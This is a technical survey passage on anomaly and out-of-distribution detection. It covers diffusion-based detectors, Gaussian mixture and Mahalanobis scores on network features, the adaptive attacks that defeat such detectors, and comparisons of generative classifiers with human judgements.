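DUO reaches an AUROC of 0.986 on the dataset pair that started the debate, and it takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. It does much worse when CIFAR-100 is the normal dataset, with an AUROC of 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA. DiffPath reaches 0.887 on the CelebA pair. CIFAR-100 has several classes of people, so labeling celebrity faces as anomalies may overstate how different they are.

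Results on other datasets depend mostly on how different the anomalies look from the normal data. With high-resolution faces as normal data, and animal faces and microscope images as anomalies, DUO's average AUROC is 0.999. It drops to 0.882 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, against house numbers and textures. On a benchmark of similar datasets, including the two CIFAR sets and a small version of ImageNet, DUO averages 0.835 and EigenScore averages 0.794.

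### How far to trust the rankings

Published results for the same method on the same pair of datasets can differ by more than the gap between competing methods. LMD, a diffusion detector that masks part of an image and fills it in again, has an AUROC of 0.821 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Javid and colleagues' table. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists 0.992. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Javid and colleagues have the higher figure, 0.834 compared with 0.557.

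Differences in set-up may explain some of this. *GEPC* (2026) describes a common protocol in which several detectors, including DiffPath, share one diffusion model trained on CelebA, regardless of which dataset counts as normal. DUO requires a diffusion model trained on the normal data. A detector's score may therefore depend on which diffusion model it uses, and a lead of a few hundredths between two tables is little evidence that one detector is better.

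Diffusion models are also not clearly the best source of anomaly scores. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* reports averages of 0.961 to 0.990 on nine of the 12 pairs, using Mahalanobis distances between features from large pretrained image networks. DUO averages 0.969 on the same nine pairs. The pretrained networks have an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on far more images than the normal dataset contains, but they need only one pass per image.

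*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that generative models are not a principled solution, and reports that a modern diffusion model can fail badly. It also points out that a worse density model can be a better detector. Suppose normal data follow $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and anomalies follow $\mathcal N(2,1)$. Scoring inputs by the true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it also penalises normal inputs far to the left. A wrong model with its mean far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. If the anomalies were at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best score depends on where the anomalies are, so a detector may do well on one group of benchmark pairs because its errors happen to suit those pairs.

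### Natural anomalies and chosen ones

All the anomalies in these benchmarks come from natural datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish their work from research on attacks because nobody constructed the house-number images to mislead a model. An AUROC measures how well a detector handles randomly drawn anomalies, but an attacker can search for one that passes. If a detector catches 95% of house-number images, 50 out of every 1,000 get through, and an attacker who can query the detector needs to find only one of them.

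An attacker can also lower an image's contrast, which raises its likelihood under Glow and may let it pass a density threshold without the attacker computing any gradients. A two-sided test partly blocks this attack, but the attacker can then aim for an ordinary likelihood, much as Tramèr and colleagues defeated deep Bayes by matching the scores of a clean image.

An adversarial example is a photograph with small changes, whereas a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in nearly every respect. The score that separates house numbers from photographs may therefore hardly change between a photograph and its adversarial version. This fits the earlier results on photographs, where Li and colleagues' thresholds on $p(x)$ missed most of the successful attacks and Fetaya and colleagues' modified Boundary Attack evaded their detector every time.

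## Detection experiments with Gaussian mixtures

Deep density models of pixels can assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. A Gaussian mixture is too simple to model the raw pixels of a photograph, but it can model a table of measurements or the features that a trained network computes from an image. On such features, mixtures detect natural anomalies fairly well. They are less reliable for adversarial examples, since some detectors with nearly perfect published scores have failed once attackers took them into account.

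### Fitting a mixture and scoring an input

If one knew which component produced each data point, estimating the weights, means and covariances of a mixture would be simple averaging. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around not knowing by alternating two steps. The E-step uses the current parameters to compute the probability that component $m$ produced point $x_n$:

$$q_n[m]=\frac{\pi_m\,\mathcal N(x_n;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x_n;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

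The M-step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. With $N_m=\sum_n q_n[m]$ and $N$ data points, the new parameters are

$$\pi_m=\frac{N_m}{N},\qquad \mu_m=\frac1{N_m}\sum_n q_n[m]\,x_n,\qquad \Sigma_m=\frac1{N_m}\sum_n q_n[m]\,(x_n-\mu_m)(x_n-\mu_m)^\top.$$

Take the five measurements 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, and start with two equally weighted components with means 1 and 4 and standard deviation 1. The E-step gives the first component almost all of the points 0 and 1, 18% of the point 3, and almost nothing of 5 and 6. The M-step then moves the means to 0.71 and 4.76, the standard deviations to 0.85 and 1.23, and the weights to 0.43 and 0.57. After this single round, the mixture gives the following log densities:

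| Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p(x)$ | −1.6 | −2.6 | −1.7 | −10.7 | −11.2 |

A threshold of −5 would accept the first three inputs and reject the last two. The input −3 is closer to its nearest mean than the input 10 is, but it scores slightly lower because its nearest component is narrower.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the training data, but EM may settle on a poor local optimum, so the result depends on the starting point. A component can also shrink onto a single data point, where its density grows without limit. Practical versions prevent this by keeping the variances from getting too small.

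### Anomalies in tables of measurements

Gaussian mixtures seem well suited to tabular data, such as records of network connections or medical measurements, but the number of parameters is a problem. With 120 columns, each full covariance matrix has 7,260 parameters.

Zong and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2018). Their model, DAGMM, uses an autoencoder to compress each record to a short code, then adds measures of the reconstruction error to that code. A second network replaces the E-step by predicting the component probabilities, and the usual M-step formulas compute the mixture's parameters. Both networks train together on a loss that combines the reconstruction error, the average negative log density and a penalty on very small variances. The anomaly score is the negative log density.

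On a well-known network intrusion dataset, DAGMM reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed anomalies and false alarms) of about 0.94. Training the autoencoder first and then fitting a mixture to its codes by EM gave only about 0.72, so joint training made a large difference. The test was favourable in some ways, because the models learned from normal records only and the threshold used the known share of anomalies. The dataset also has more attacks than ordinary connections, so Zong and colleagues treated the ordinary connections as the anomalies.

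DAGMM did not keep this lead in independent comparisons. *ADBench* (Han et al., 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets. None of the unsupervised detectors was significantly better than the others, and the deep ones, including DAGMM, did worse than simpler methods. *ADBench* used default settings and left anomalies in the unsupervised training data, so part of DAGMM's decline may come from harder conditions. But someone with no labelled anomalies can't tune a detector either. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) later compared 33 detectors on 52 tabular datasets, and the two methods that did best do not fit mixtures. A method based on random splits of the data did best overall, and one based on distances to nearest neighbours did best where anomalies were unusual only relative to nearby points.

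### The Mahalanobis score

For images, the usual approach is to fit one Gaussian per class to the features of a network that somebody has already trained. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that all classes share one covariance. If $f$ is the feature vector of an image, the log density under class $y$ is then

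$$\log p(f\mid y)=C-\tfrac12M_y,\qquad M_y=(f-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_y),$$

where $C$ is the same for every class. The squared Mahalanobis distance $M_y$ therefore contains all the information about how well each class explains the features, and the distance to the closest class serves as the anomaly score.

Lee and colleagues compute this score at several layers. At each layer, they nudge the image to bring its features closer to the nearest class, then measure the distance. A logistic regression combines the layers' scores into one. Fitting its weights requires both normal and abnormal examples, so this version is not purely a density model of normal data.

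The assumption of a shared covariance has a theoretical motivation. Expanding the square gives

$$-\tfrac12M_y=\mu_y^\top\Sigma^{-1}f-\tfrac12\mu_y^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_y-\tfrac12f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f.$$

The last term does not depend on the class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The remaining terms are linear in $f$, like the logits from an ordinary network's last layer. A softmax classifier is therefore consistent with Gaussian classes that share a covariance.

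The cancelled term matters for detection because it grows with distance from the data. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) criticises scores computed from logits for omitting it. In the earlier example with classes at −2 and 2, the linear logits are $-2x-2$ and $2x-2$. The energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, is 2 at $x=2$ and 18 at $x=10$. A higher score is supposed to mean a more normal input, so the outlier at $x=10$ ranks above the centre of a class. Restoring the cancelled term gives the true log density up to a constant, and Morteza and Li call this corrected score GEM.

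They compared the scores on the same trained networks, using six other image datasets as anomalies. Each cell in the table below gives the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images, followed by the AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.0% / 0.909 | 80.4% / 0.755 |
| Energy from logits | 33.0% / 0.919 | 73.6% / 0.796 |
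| Mahalanobis distance | 37.0% / 0.932 | 57.0% / 0.827 |
| GEM | 37.2% / 0.932 | 57.0% / 0.827 |

The two Gaussian scores are clearly better on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 they have the best AUROC, but the energy score misses fewer anomalies at this threshold. Unlike the distance to the closest class, GEM is the correct density under the Gaussian assumption. The difference hardly matters in practice, because with $k$ equally common classes the two log scores differ by at most $\ln k$, or 2.3 nats for ten classes.

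The Mahalanobis distance's detection performance depends heavily on the network, which fits the high scores it reached with large pretrained networks on the CIFAR benchmarks. Müller and Hein reported in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that the length of the feature vectors varies strongly in many networks, which violates the Gaussian assumption. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

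### Separate covariances and several components

A covariance shared across classes is consistent with a softmax, but the features of a trained network may not have one. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and its two outputs formed two clusters of visibly different shapes. The softmax argument also concerns only the last layer and gives no reason to expect a shared covariance in earlier layers.

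A poorly fitting shared covariance can reverse how inputs rank as anomalies. Suppose a feature has standard deviation 1 in one class and 3 in another, with the class means far apart. Pooling the variances gives $(1+9)/2=5$, or a standard deviation of 2.24. An input 4 units from the narrow class's mean is then only 1.8 standard deviations away, and an input 5 units from the wide class's mean is 2.2 away. The second input looks more anomalous, although it is an ordinary member of its class and the first is a four-sigma outlier. With separate covariances, the score needs the term $\log\det\Sigma_y$ as well as the Mahalanobis distance, because that term differs between classes.

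Some classes do not fit any single Gaussian. If a class's features lie around an ellipse, a single Gaussian has its highest density at the empty centre. Ahuja and colleagues show that a mixture of ten Gaussians can follow the curve.

The experiments covered all three densities on three layers of each network. The anomalies were images from other datasets and adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The table gives some of the AUROC values. The MNIST values come from the innermost of the three layers, and the CIFAR-10 values come from the middle of the three layers in a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network.

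| Normal data and anomalies | Shared covariance | Separate covariances | Mixture per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.890 | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| MNIST / adversarial digits | 0.626 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.733 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 / adversarial images | 0.903 | 0.925 | 0.927 |

Averaged over all datasets, separate covariances raised the AUROC by 1.5 points at the output layer and 9.0 points at the innermost layer. One would expect this if the shared covariance is a fair approximation only near the softmax. However, for one pair of datasets on a ResNet, the shared covariance did best at the inner layers and the mixture did worst.

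Mixtures were no better on average than separate Gaussians, probably because they have more parameters to estimate. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than it has dimensions cannot be inverted, and each additional component leaves fewer examples for the others. Ahuja and colleagues therefore average neighbouring values in the large layers and project the features onto the directions that contain 99.5% of their variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions. Another remedy is to shrink the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) does this for a Mahalanobis detector that uses a language model's internal features to flag prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training.

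The method also worked on video. A classifier of human activities labeled 84.1% of clips correctly, but only 4.2% after an attack that added a four-pixel-wide border to every frame. The classifier was more confident on the attacked clips than on clean ones, so using its confidence to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.12. Separate Gaussians fitted to its logits reached 0.994, and Gaussians with a shared covariance reached 0.832. The attacker in this test knew the classifier but did not try to evade the detector.

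### What features keep and what they lose

A Gaussian is better suited to a classifier's features than to pixels, because the features have fewer dimensions and training has removed much of the class-irrelevant variation that dominates a likelihood over pixels. In *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020) give similar reasons for modelling features, which they describe as less noisy and richer in meaning.

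The removal can also hide anomalies, because many different images share the same features and a density over features gives them all the same score. In the earlier two-feature example, the class depends only on the first feature, so a network trained on labels may discard the second. An input with a normal first feature and a second feature fifty standard deviations from its mean would then pass any test on the network's features, though a density over the inputs would reject it.

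This loss of information also helps attackers, who can control the density by controlling the features, as with the deep Bayes models trained on VGG16 features. The arguments for generative classifiers depend on the model having to account for the whole input, but a Gaussian fitted to a discriminative network's features only has to account for the information those features retain.

### Training a network to produce Gaussian features

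Instead of fitting a mixture to whatever features a network happens to have, one can train the network to produce features that suit a mixture. Wan and colleagues place one Gaussian with unit covariance at a learned mean for each of $K$ classes. For an image with label $y$ and features $f$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\mathcal N(f;\mu_y,I)}{\sum_k\mathcal N(f;\mu_k,I)}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k}\|f-\mu_k\|^2.$$

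The first term is the ordinary classification loss under Bayes' rule. On its own, it would let features lie far from every mean, as long as the correct one was closest. The second term discourages this. It comes from a lower bound on the log density, because maximising the density itself let the features collapse to a point or grow without limit. Wan and colleagues also add a margin that requires each feature to be closer to its own mean than to any other, by a gap that increases with the feature's distance from its own mean.

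The second term measures the distance to all the means, including those of the wrong classes, so it also pulls the classes towards each other. According to an approximate formula in the paper, the best arrangement has all means equally far apart, at a distance of about 2.7 for ten classes and $\lambda=0.1$, the value used for image classification. At that distance, ten unit Gaussians would overlap enough that about a third of inputs would be misclassified. The networks' error on CIFAR-10 was 5% to 7%, so their features must be packed more tightly around the means than unit Gaussians would be, perhaps because of the margin. The mixture in the loss is therefore better seen as a way of arranging the classes than as an accurate density. For detection, Wan and colleagues used a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each training example.

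The detector worked very well on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored it, with an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.993 for four attacks. The same detector scored between 0.602 and 0.854 when applied to an ordinary network's features. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the AUROC was between 0.926 and 0.995.

*GMMSeg* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a network and Gaussian mixtures separately for semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. Each class has a mixture of five Gaussians over 64 features. EM fits the mixtures without using the classification loss, while the network learns only from that loss and treats the mixtures as fixed. The two steps alternate throughout training, and a stored set of recent features gives EM enough data.

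Ordinary EM converged slowly, so Liang and colleagues required each class's pixels to be divided evenly among its five components. With one round of EM per training step, this raised the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions from 42.7% to 46.0% on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. One component per class gave 44.2%, and using more than five didn't improve the result further.

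The resulting classifiers outperformed their softmax counterparts by 0.5 to 1.7 points across four network designs and three datasets. When Liang and colleagues instead fitted the mixtures to an already trained softmax network, the overlap on ADE20K fell to 31.6%. Ahuja and colleagues had lost no accuracy by fitting densities after training, but their image experiments had at most ten classes and they used full covariances. GMMSeg's covariances are diagonal, and softmax training does not constrain a network's features to match them.

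Liang and colleagues tested anomaly detection on street scenes with unexpected objects, such as crates on the road. The networks below share one basic design and were trained without anomalies. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. The last column gives the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous ones.

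| Score | AUROC | Average precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.870 | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.925 | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| Rescaled logits (SML) | 0.969 | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| GMMSeg, mixtures trained on labels | 0.898 | 17.7% | 51.8% |
| GMMSeg, mixtures fitted by EM | 0.973 | 43.5% | 13.1% |

The models in the last two rows use the same network and the same kind of mixture, and they segment ordinary street scenes equally well, at 81.0% and 81.1% overlap. They differ only in whether the mixture's parameters maximise the density of the features or the probability of the labels, and only maximising the density of the features gives good detection. Using a mixture is therefore not enough to make a classifier usefully generative, because training on labels alone leaves its density as arbitrary as a softmax network's.

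The rescaled logits nearly match GMMSeg here without any density model, though the gap is wider on a second set of unusual road scenes (0.820 against 0.847). Precision is also low, because anomalous pixels are so rare that even with an AUROC of 0.973, false alarms outnumber detections at many thresholds.

### When the mixture is exactly right

Real features only approximate a mixture. Morteza and Li ask how well a density detects anomalies when the Gaussian model is exactly true. In their main example, $k$ classes have means at distance $r$ from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other, and the anomalies come from a Gaussian centred at the origin. All covariances are the identity. Their measure of performance is the average density score of normal inputs minus that of anomalies. Working out the averages in their formula gives

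$$D=2^{-d/2}\Big[1-e^{-r^2/4}-(k-1)\big(e^{-r^2/4}-e^{-r^2/2}\big)\Big],$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Since the last bracket is positive, $D$ shrinks as classes are added. At $r=2$ it turns negative with four classes, which means that anomalies have a higher density on average than normal inputs do. The origin is fairly close to every class, so all of them add to the density there.

Their simulations confirmed that anomalies become easier to detect as $r$ grows and harder as the number of classes or dimensions grows. Dimension matters because a normal input's squared distance to its own class mean varies more in higher dimensions, with a standard deviation of 14 in 100 dimensions and 32 in 512. At $r=10$, an anomaly's squared distance to any given class mean is on average only 100 larger than that normal distance. By a rough calculation for ten classes, a detector that uses the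 exact density and accepts 95% of normal inputs misses about 1% of the anomalies in 100 dimensions and about 30% in 512.

For these anomalies, measuring only how far an input extends in the direction of each class mean works better than a threshold on the true density, which Morteza and Li call the ideal detector. Normal inputs extend about 10 units towards their own class mean and anomalies about 0 units towards any class mean, both with standard deviation 1, so this measure separates the two almost perfectly in any number of dimensions. The density does worse because it also counts distance along hundreds of directions in which normal inputs and anomalies do not differ. A network trained to classify tends to discard such directions, which is another reason densities work better on its features than on pixels.

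### Confidence that must fall far from the data

Detection guarantees of another kind limit the classifier's confidence directly. For networks built from the common ReLU units, Hein and colleagues had proved in 2019 that confidence can become arbitrarily high far from the training data. Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built a mixture density into the classifier to rule this out. Their method, called CCU, models normal images with one mixture and everything else with a second, wider one. If an input belongs to the second, all $K$ classes should be equally likely. With both sources equally common, the prediction is

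$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\hat p(y\mid x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $\hat p(y\mid x)$ is the output of an ordinary network. Let $\rho=p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Since $\hat p$ is at most 1, the confidence can never exceed

$$\frac{\rho+1/K}{\rho+1},$$

whatever the network does. Every component of the outer mixture is wider than every component of the inner one, so $\rho$ goes to zero far from the data and the limit falls to $1/K$.

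As a one-dimensional example with ten classes, let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be Gaussians centred at zero with standard deviations 1 and 2. Then $\rho=2e^{-0.375x^2}$. The confidence is at most 15.8% at $x=3$ and at most 10.02% at $x=5$, barely above the 10% of a random guess. The limit also holds over neighbourhoods, so an attacker who can move an input from 5 to anywhere between 4 and 6 cannot raise the confidence above 10.5%. In high dimensions, $\rho$ is very large near the data, so the limit does not interfere with ordinary predictions.

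The proof needs no assumption about the network and holds even if the mixtures fit the data badly. But it gives a useful bound on confidence only for inputs with small $\rho$. A photograph of an unfamiliar object may not be far from the normal photographs in pixel space, and the formula then allows almost full confidence.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the results above for adversarial examples come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Such tests can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten published detectors, including one based on kernel densities of features, and defeated all ten. Properties that researchers had thought typical of adversarial examples were specific to the attacks they had tried. Some detectors also worked much better on MNIST's handwritten digits than on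 photographs, so Carlini and Wagner advised against testing on MNIST alone.

Wan and colleagues repeated the test of the kernel density detector on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed by Carlini and Wagner. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) studied natural anomalies instead. They changed images from six other datasets, within a small $L_\infty$ budget, so that each detector would accept them. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with and without an attack on the detector.

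| Detector | Inputs to detect | Detector not attacked | Detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, ordinary features | Adversarial examples | 0.765 | 0.538 |
| Kernel density, mixture-loss features | Adversarial examples | 0.992 | 0.843 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Other datasets | 0.903 | 0.125 |
| CCU | Other datasets | 0.989 | 0.004 |
| ATOM | Other datasets | 0.992 | 0.889 |

After the attack, CCU nearly always scores the anomalies as more normal than the normal images. This does not contradict its proof, because images from other datasets lie outside the region the proof covers, and the attack can therefore easily produce high confidence on them.

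The mixture loss held up better than the other density-based detectors, and fooling it took about six times as much distortion as fooling the detector on ordinary features. But the attack still succeeded for 70.1% of images, and this figure probably understates the weakness. Wan and colleagues counted a success only if the altered image scored at least as normal as the median training image. A real detector has to accept far more than half of normal images, so an altered image could pass with a much less normal score. Wan and colleagues were also testing their own method, as the creators of deep Bayes were in its first tests.

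ATOM is a discriminative classifier with an extra class for anomalies, not a density model. It is trained on slightly altered outliers that are hard for it to recognise. Here, as with classification, training against attacks improved detection much more than a better density model did.

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) observed that adversarial examples form their own clusters in feature space. These overlap with the clusters of normal images, so distance to a class mean cannot separate them. Their method uses one fixed Gaussian per class plus one for adversarial examples, and trains the network on newly generated attacks to move successful ones into the adversarial cluster.

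The attacker had full knowledge of each detector, and thresholds were set to reject 1% of normal images. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images for which an attack both changed the label and escaped detection. The last column takes the worst of ten attacks under four norms.

| Detector | $L_\infty$, budget 0.03 | Worst of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% |
| Class Gaussians, trained on attacks | 55% | 94% |
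| Class Gaussians plus adversarial cluster | 40% | 72% |
| Adversarial training (Madry), low confidence rejected | 44% | 98% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES), low confidence rejected | 40% | 99% |

The Mahalanobis detector stopped none of the attacks. The extra cluster helped, especially against types of perturbation that the networks had not seen in training. But at the usual $L_\infty$ budget, a standard adversarially trained network that rejects uncertain predictions did as well. A 72% failure rate is also far too high for a working defence, and the detector's designers again chose the attacks used in the comparison.

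### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as withstanding them

Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that rejecting a suspicious input is no easier than working out its correct label, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation size.

A classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and gives every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ either the correct label or a rejection. One can turn it into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $x'$, the new classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that input.

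This new classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. If an attacker moves $x$ to some $x'$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away, the search will find an accepted input, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. The search may stop at a different accepted input, but by the triangle inequality that input is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$. Within that distance, the detector accepts only inputs that are labeled correctly, so the returned label is correct.

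The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$. The detector accepts clean images. If an altered image is within $\varepsilon$ of a clean one, the midpoint between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the altered image either gets the same correct label or is rejected.

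The construction is useless as a practical defence because nobody can search all the inputs around a photograph. For the same reason, the theorem's main caveat is that a fast robust detector could exist where the only robust classifiers are impossibly slow. The theorem does exclude a detector that succeeds because detection needs less information about the data than robust classification does.

Tramèr recommends using the theorem to check published claims. If a detector appears to stop 95% of attacks at a budget of 8/255, that result implies that a slow classifier exists with about the same robust accuracy at 4/255. When researchers have no idea how to build such a classifier, however long it runs, it is more likely that the detector was tested against a weak attack. Tramèr applied the check to 13 published detectors, and for 11 of them the claims implied robustness far beyond that of the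 best known classifiers.

The results of Joe and colleagues easily pass this check. Their detector has a clean accuracy of 84% and the attacker succeeds 40% of the time, so it is robust on about half of all images at a budget of 0.03. That implies a slow classifier with about 50% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.015, and adversarially trained networks already exceed that accuracy at 0.03. By the same check, the robustness claimed for the Gaussian-mixture autoencoder on house numbers looks much less plausible.

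The theorem concerns small changes to images that the classifier would otherwise label correctly. It does not imply that natural anomalies, such as crates on a road, are hard to detect. A well-fitted Gaussian mixture on good features remains a reasonable detector for these and needs little compute.

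## Comparisons with human judgement and tests on shifted data

If modelling the whole input makes a generative classifier rely on what defines a class, the benefits should also appear on inputs that nobody has attacked. The classifier should make roughly the same mistakes as people and depend less on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network trained on images where cows usually stand on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

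### Images on which two models disagree

Most good classifiers agree with people and with each other on ordinary test images, so it is hard to tell from these images how the classifiers differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, constructed images on which two models give incompatible answers, so that at least one model must be wrong and people can judge which.

To find an image in which model A sees class $a$ and model B sees class $b$, they maximised the score

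$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\}.$$

Each class has its own yes-or-no output, so a model can detect several digits in one image, or none. Suppose model A assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while model B assigns 0.1 to the 7 and 0.8 to the 3. The image's score is the smallest of the two high probabilities (0.9 and 0.8) and one minus each low probability (0.95 and 0.9), which is 0.8. The search started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score. An image counted as controversial if it scored 0.75 or above.

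Every controversial image is, in a broad sense, an adversarial example for at least one of the two models. But the search starts from noise instead of a photograph, and there is no limit on how much it can change the image. Gradient masking can't make a model look good in this test, because the search would then fail to produce an image that the model classifies confidently.

For handwritten digits, Golan and colleagues compared nine models, using 100 ordinary digits and 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image. For photographs, 60 people rated images from seven CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the average correlation between a model's ratings and a person's for some of these models.

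| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | | | |
| ABS | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Kernel density of pixels | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 |
| Convolutional network | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| JEM, 20 refinement steps | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |
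| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| Convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Same architecture as JEM, labels only | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Kernel density of pixels | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |

ABS, the classifier that reconstructs each digit, matched human judgements best overall. When two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed about an image, people usually saw no digit in it. When one of them disagreed with ABS, people usually saw the digit that matched ABS's answer. Golan and colleagues tried to give discriminative networks the same advantages by training a separate network for each digit, adding non-digits to the training data, or starting from features learned on ImageNet. None of these changes made the networks match human judgements as well as ABS did.

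However, the ranking depends on the mix of images. ABS did worse than every discriminative model on ordinary digits. Its overall lead comes from the controversial images, which made up 720 of the 820 images.

The results on photographs are less favourable to density modelling. JEM, the hybrid energy-based model, agreed with people on controversial images about twice as well as a network with the same architecture that learned only from labels. But adversarially trained networks did almost as well as JEM, and the difference was not statistically significant. The kernel density classifier, which is purely generative, came last. On these photographs, models that were more resistant to attack therefore tended to agree more with people, whether or not they had learned a density. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

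### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

Larger image generators allow comparisons on more realistic pictures. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned the text-to-image models Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti into classifiers. The first two are diffusion models, and Parti is autoregressive. The comparison group included 52 discriminative networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, three versions of the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer ViT-22B, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The test images came from 17 datasets of sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and other alterations, for which 90 people had provided 85,120 judgements.

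Each image in one dataset combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. A classifier's shape bias is the number of its answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a classifier names the shape in 600 of 1,000 images, the texture in 200 and something else in 200, its shape bias is 75%.

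Error consistency measures whether a model and a person fail on the same images more often than chance would predict. Two observers who are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance. If they match on 88%, the error consistency is $(0.88-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.33$.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
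| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People have an average shape bias of 96%, and all three generative classifiers are close to that. Imagen has the highest error consistency of any model tested, though still well below that between two people. But ViT-22B leads by nine points in accuracy, and CLIP with 80 prompts equals Imagen. All three generative classifiers are much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

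These comparisons can't isolate the effect of generative modelling because the models also differ in size, training data and image resolution. The image generators also learned from captions, while most of the discriminative networks learned from class labels. CLIP learned from captions too, and its shape bias was 80% when it used a single prompt, as the generative classifiers did. Using 80 prompts lowered its shape bias to 57% but raised its accuracy by 16 points, so a more human-like shape bias doesn't necessarily mean better recognition.

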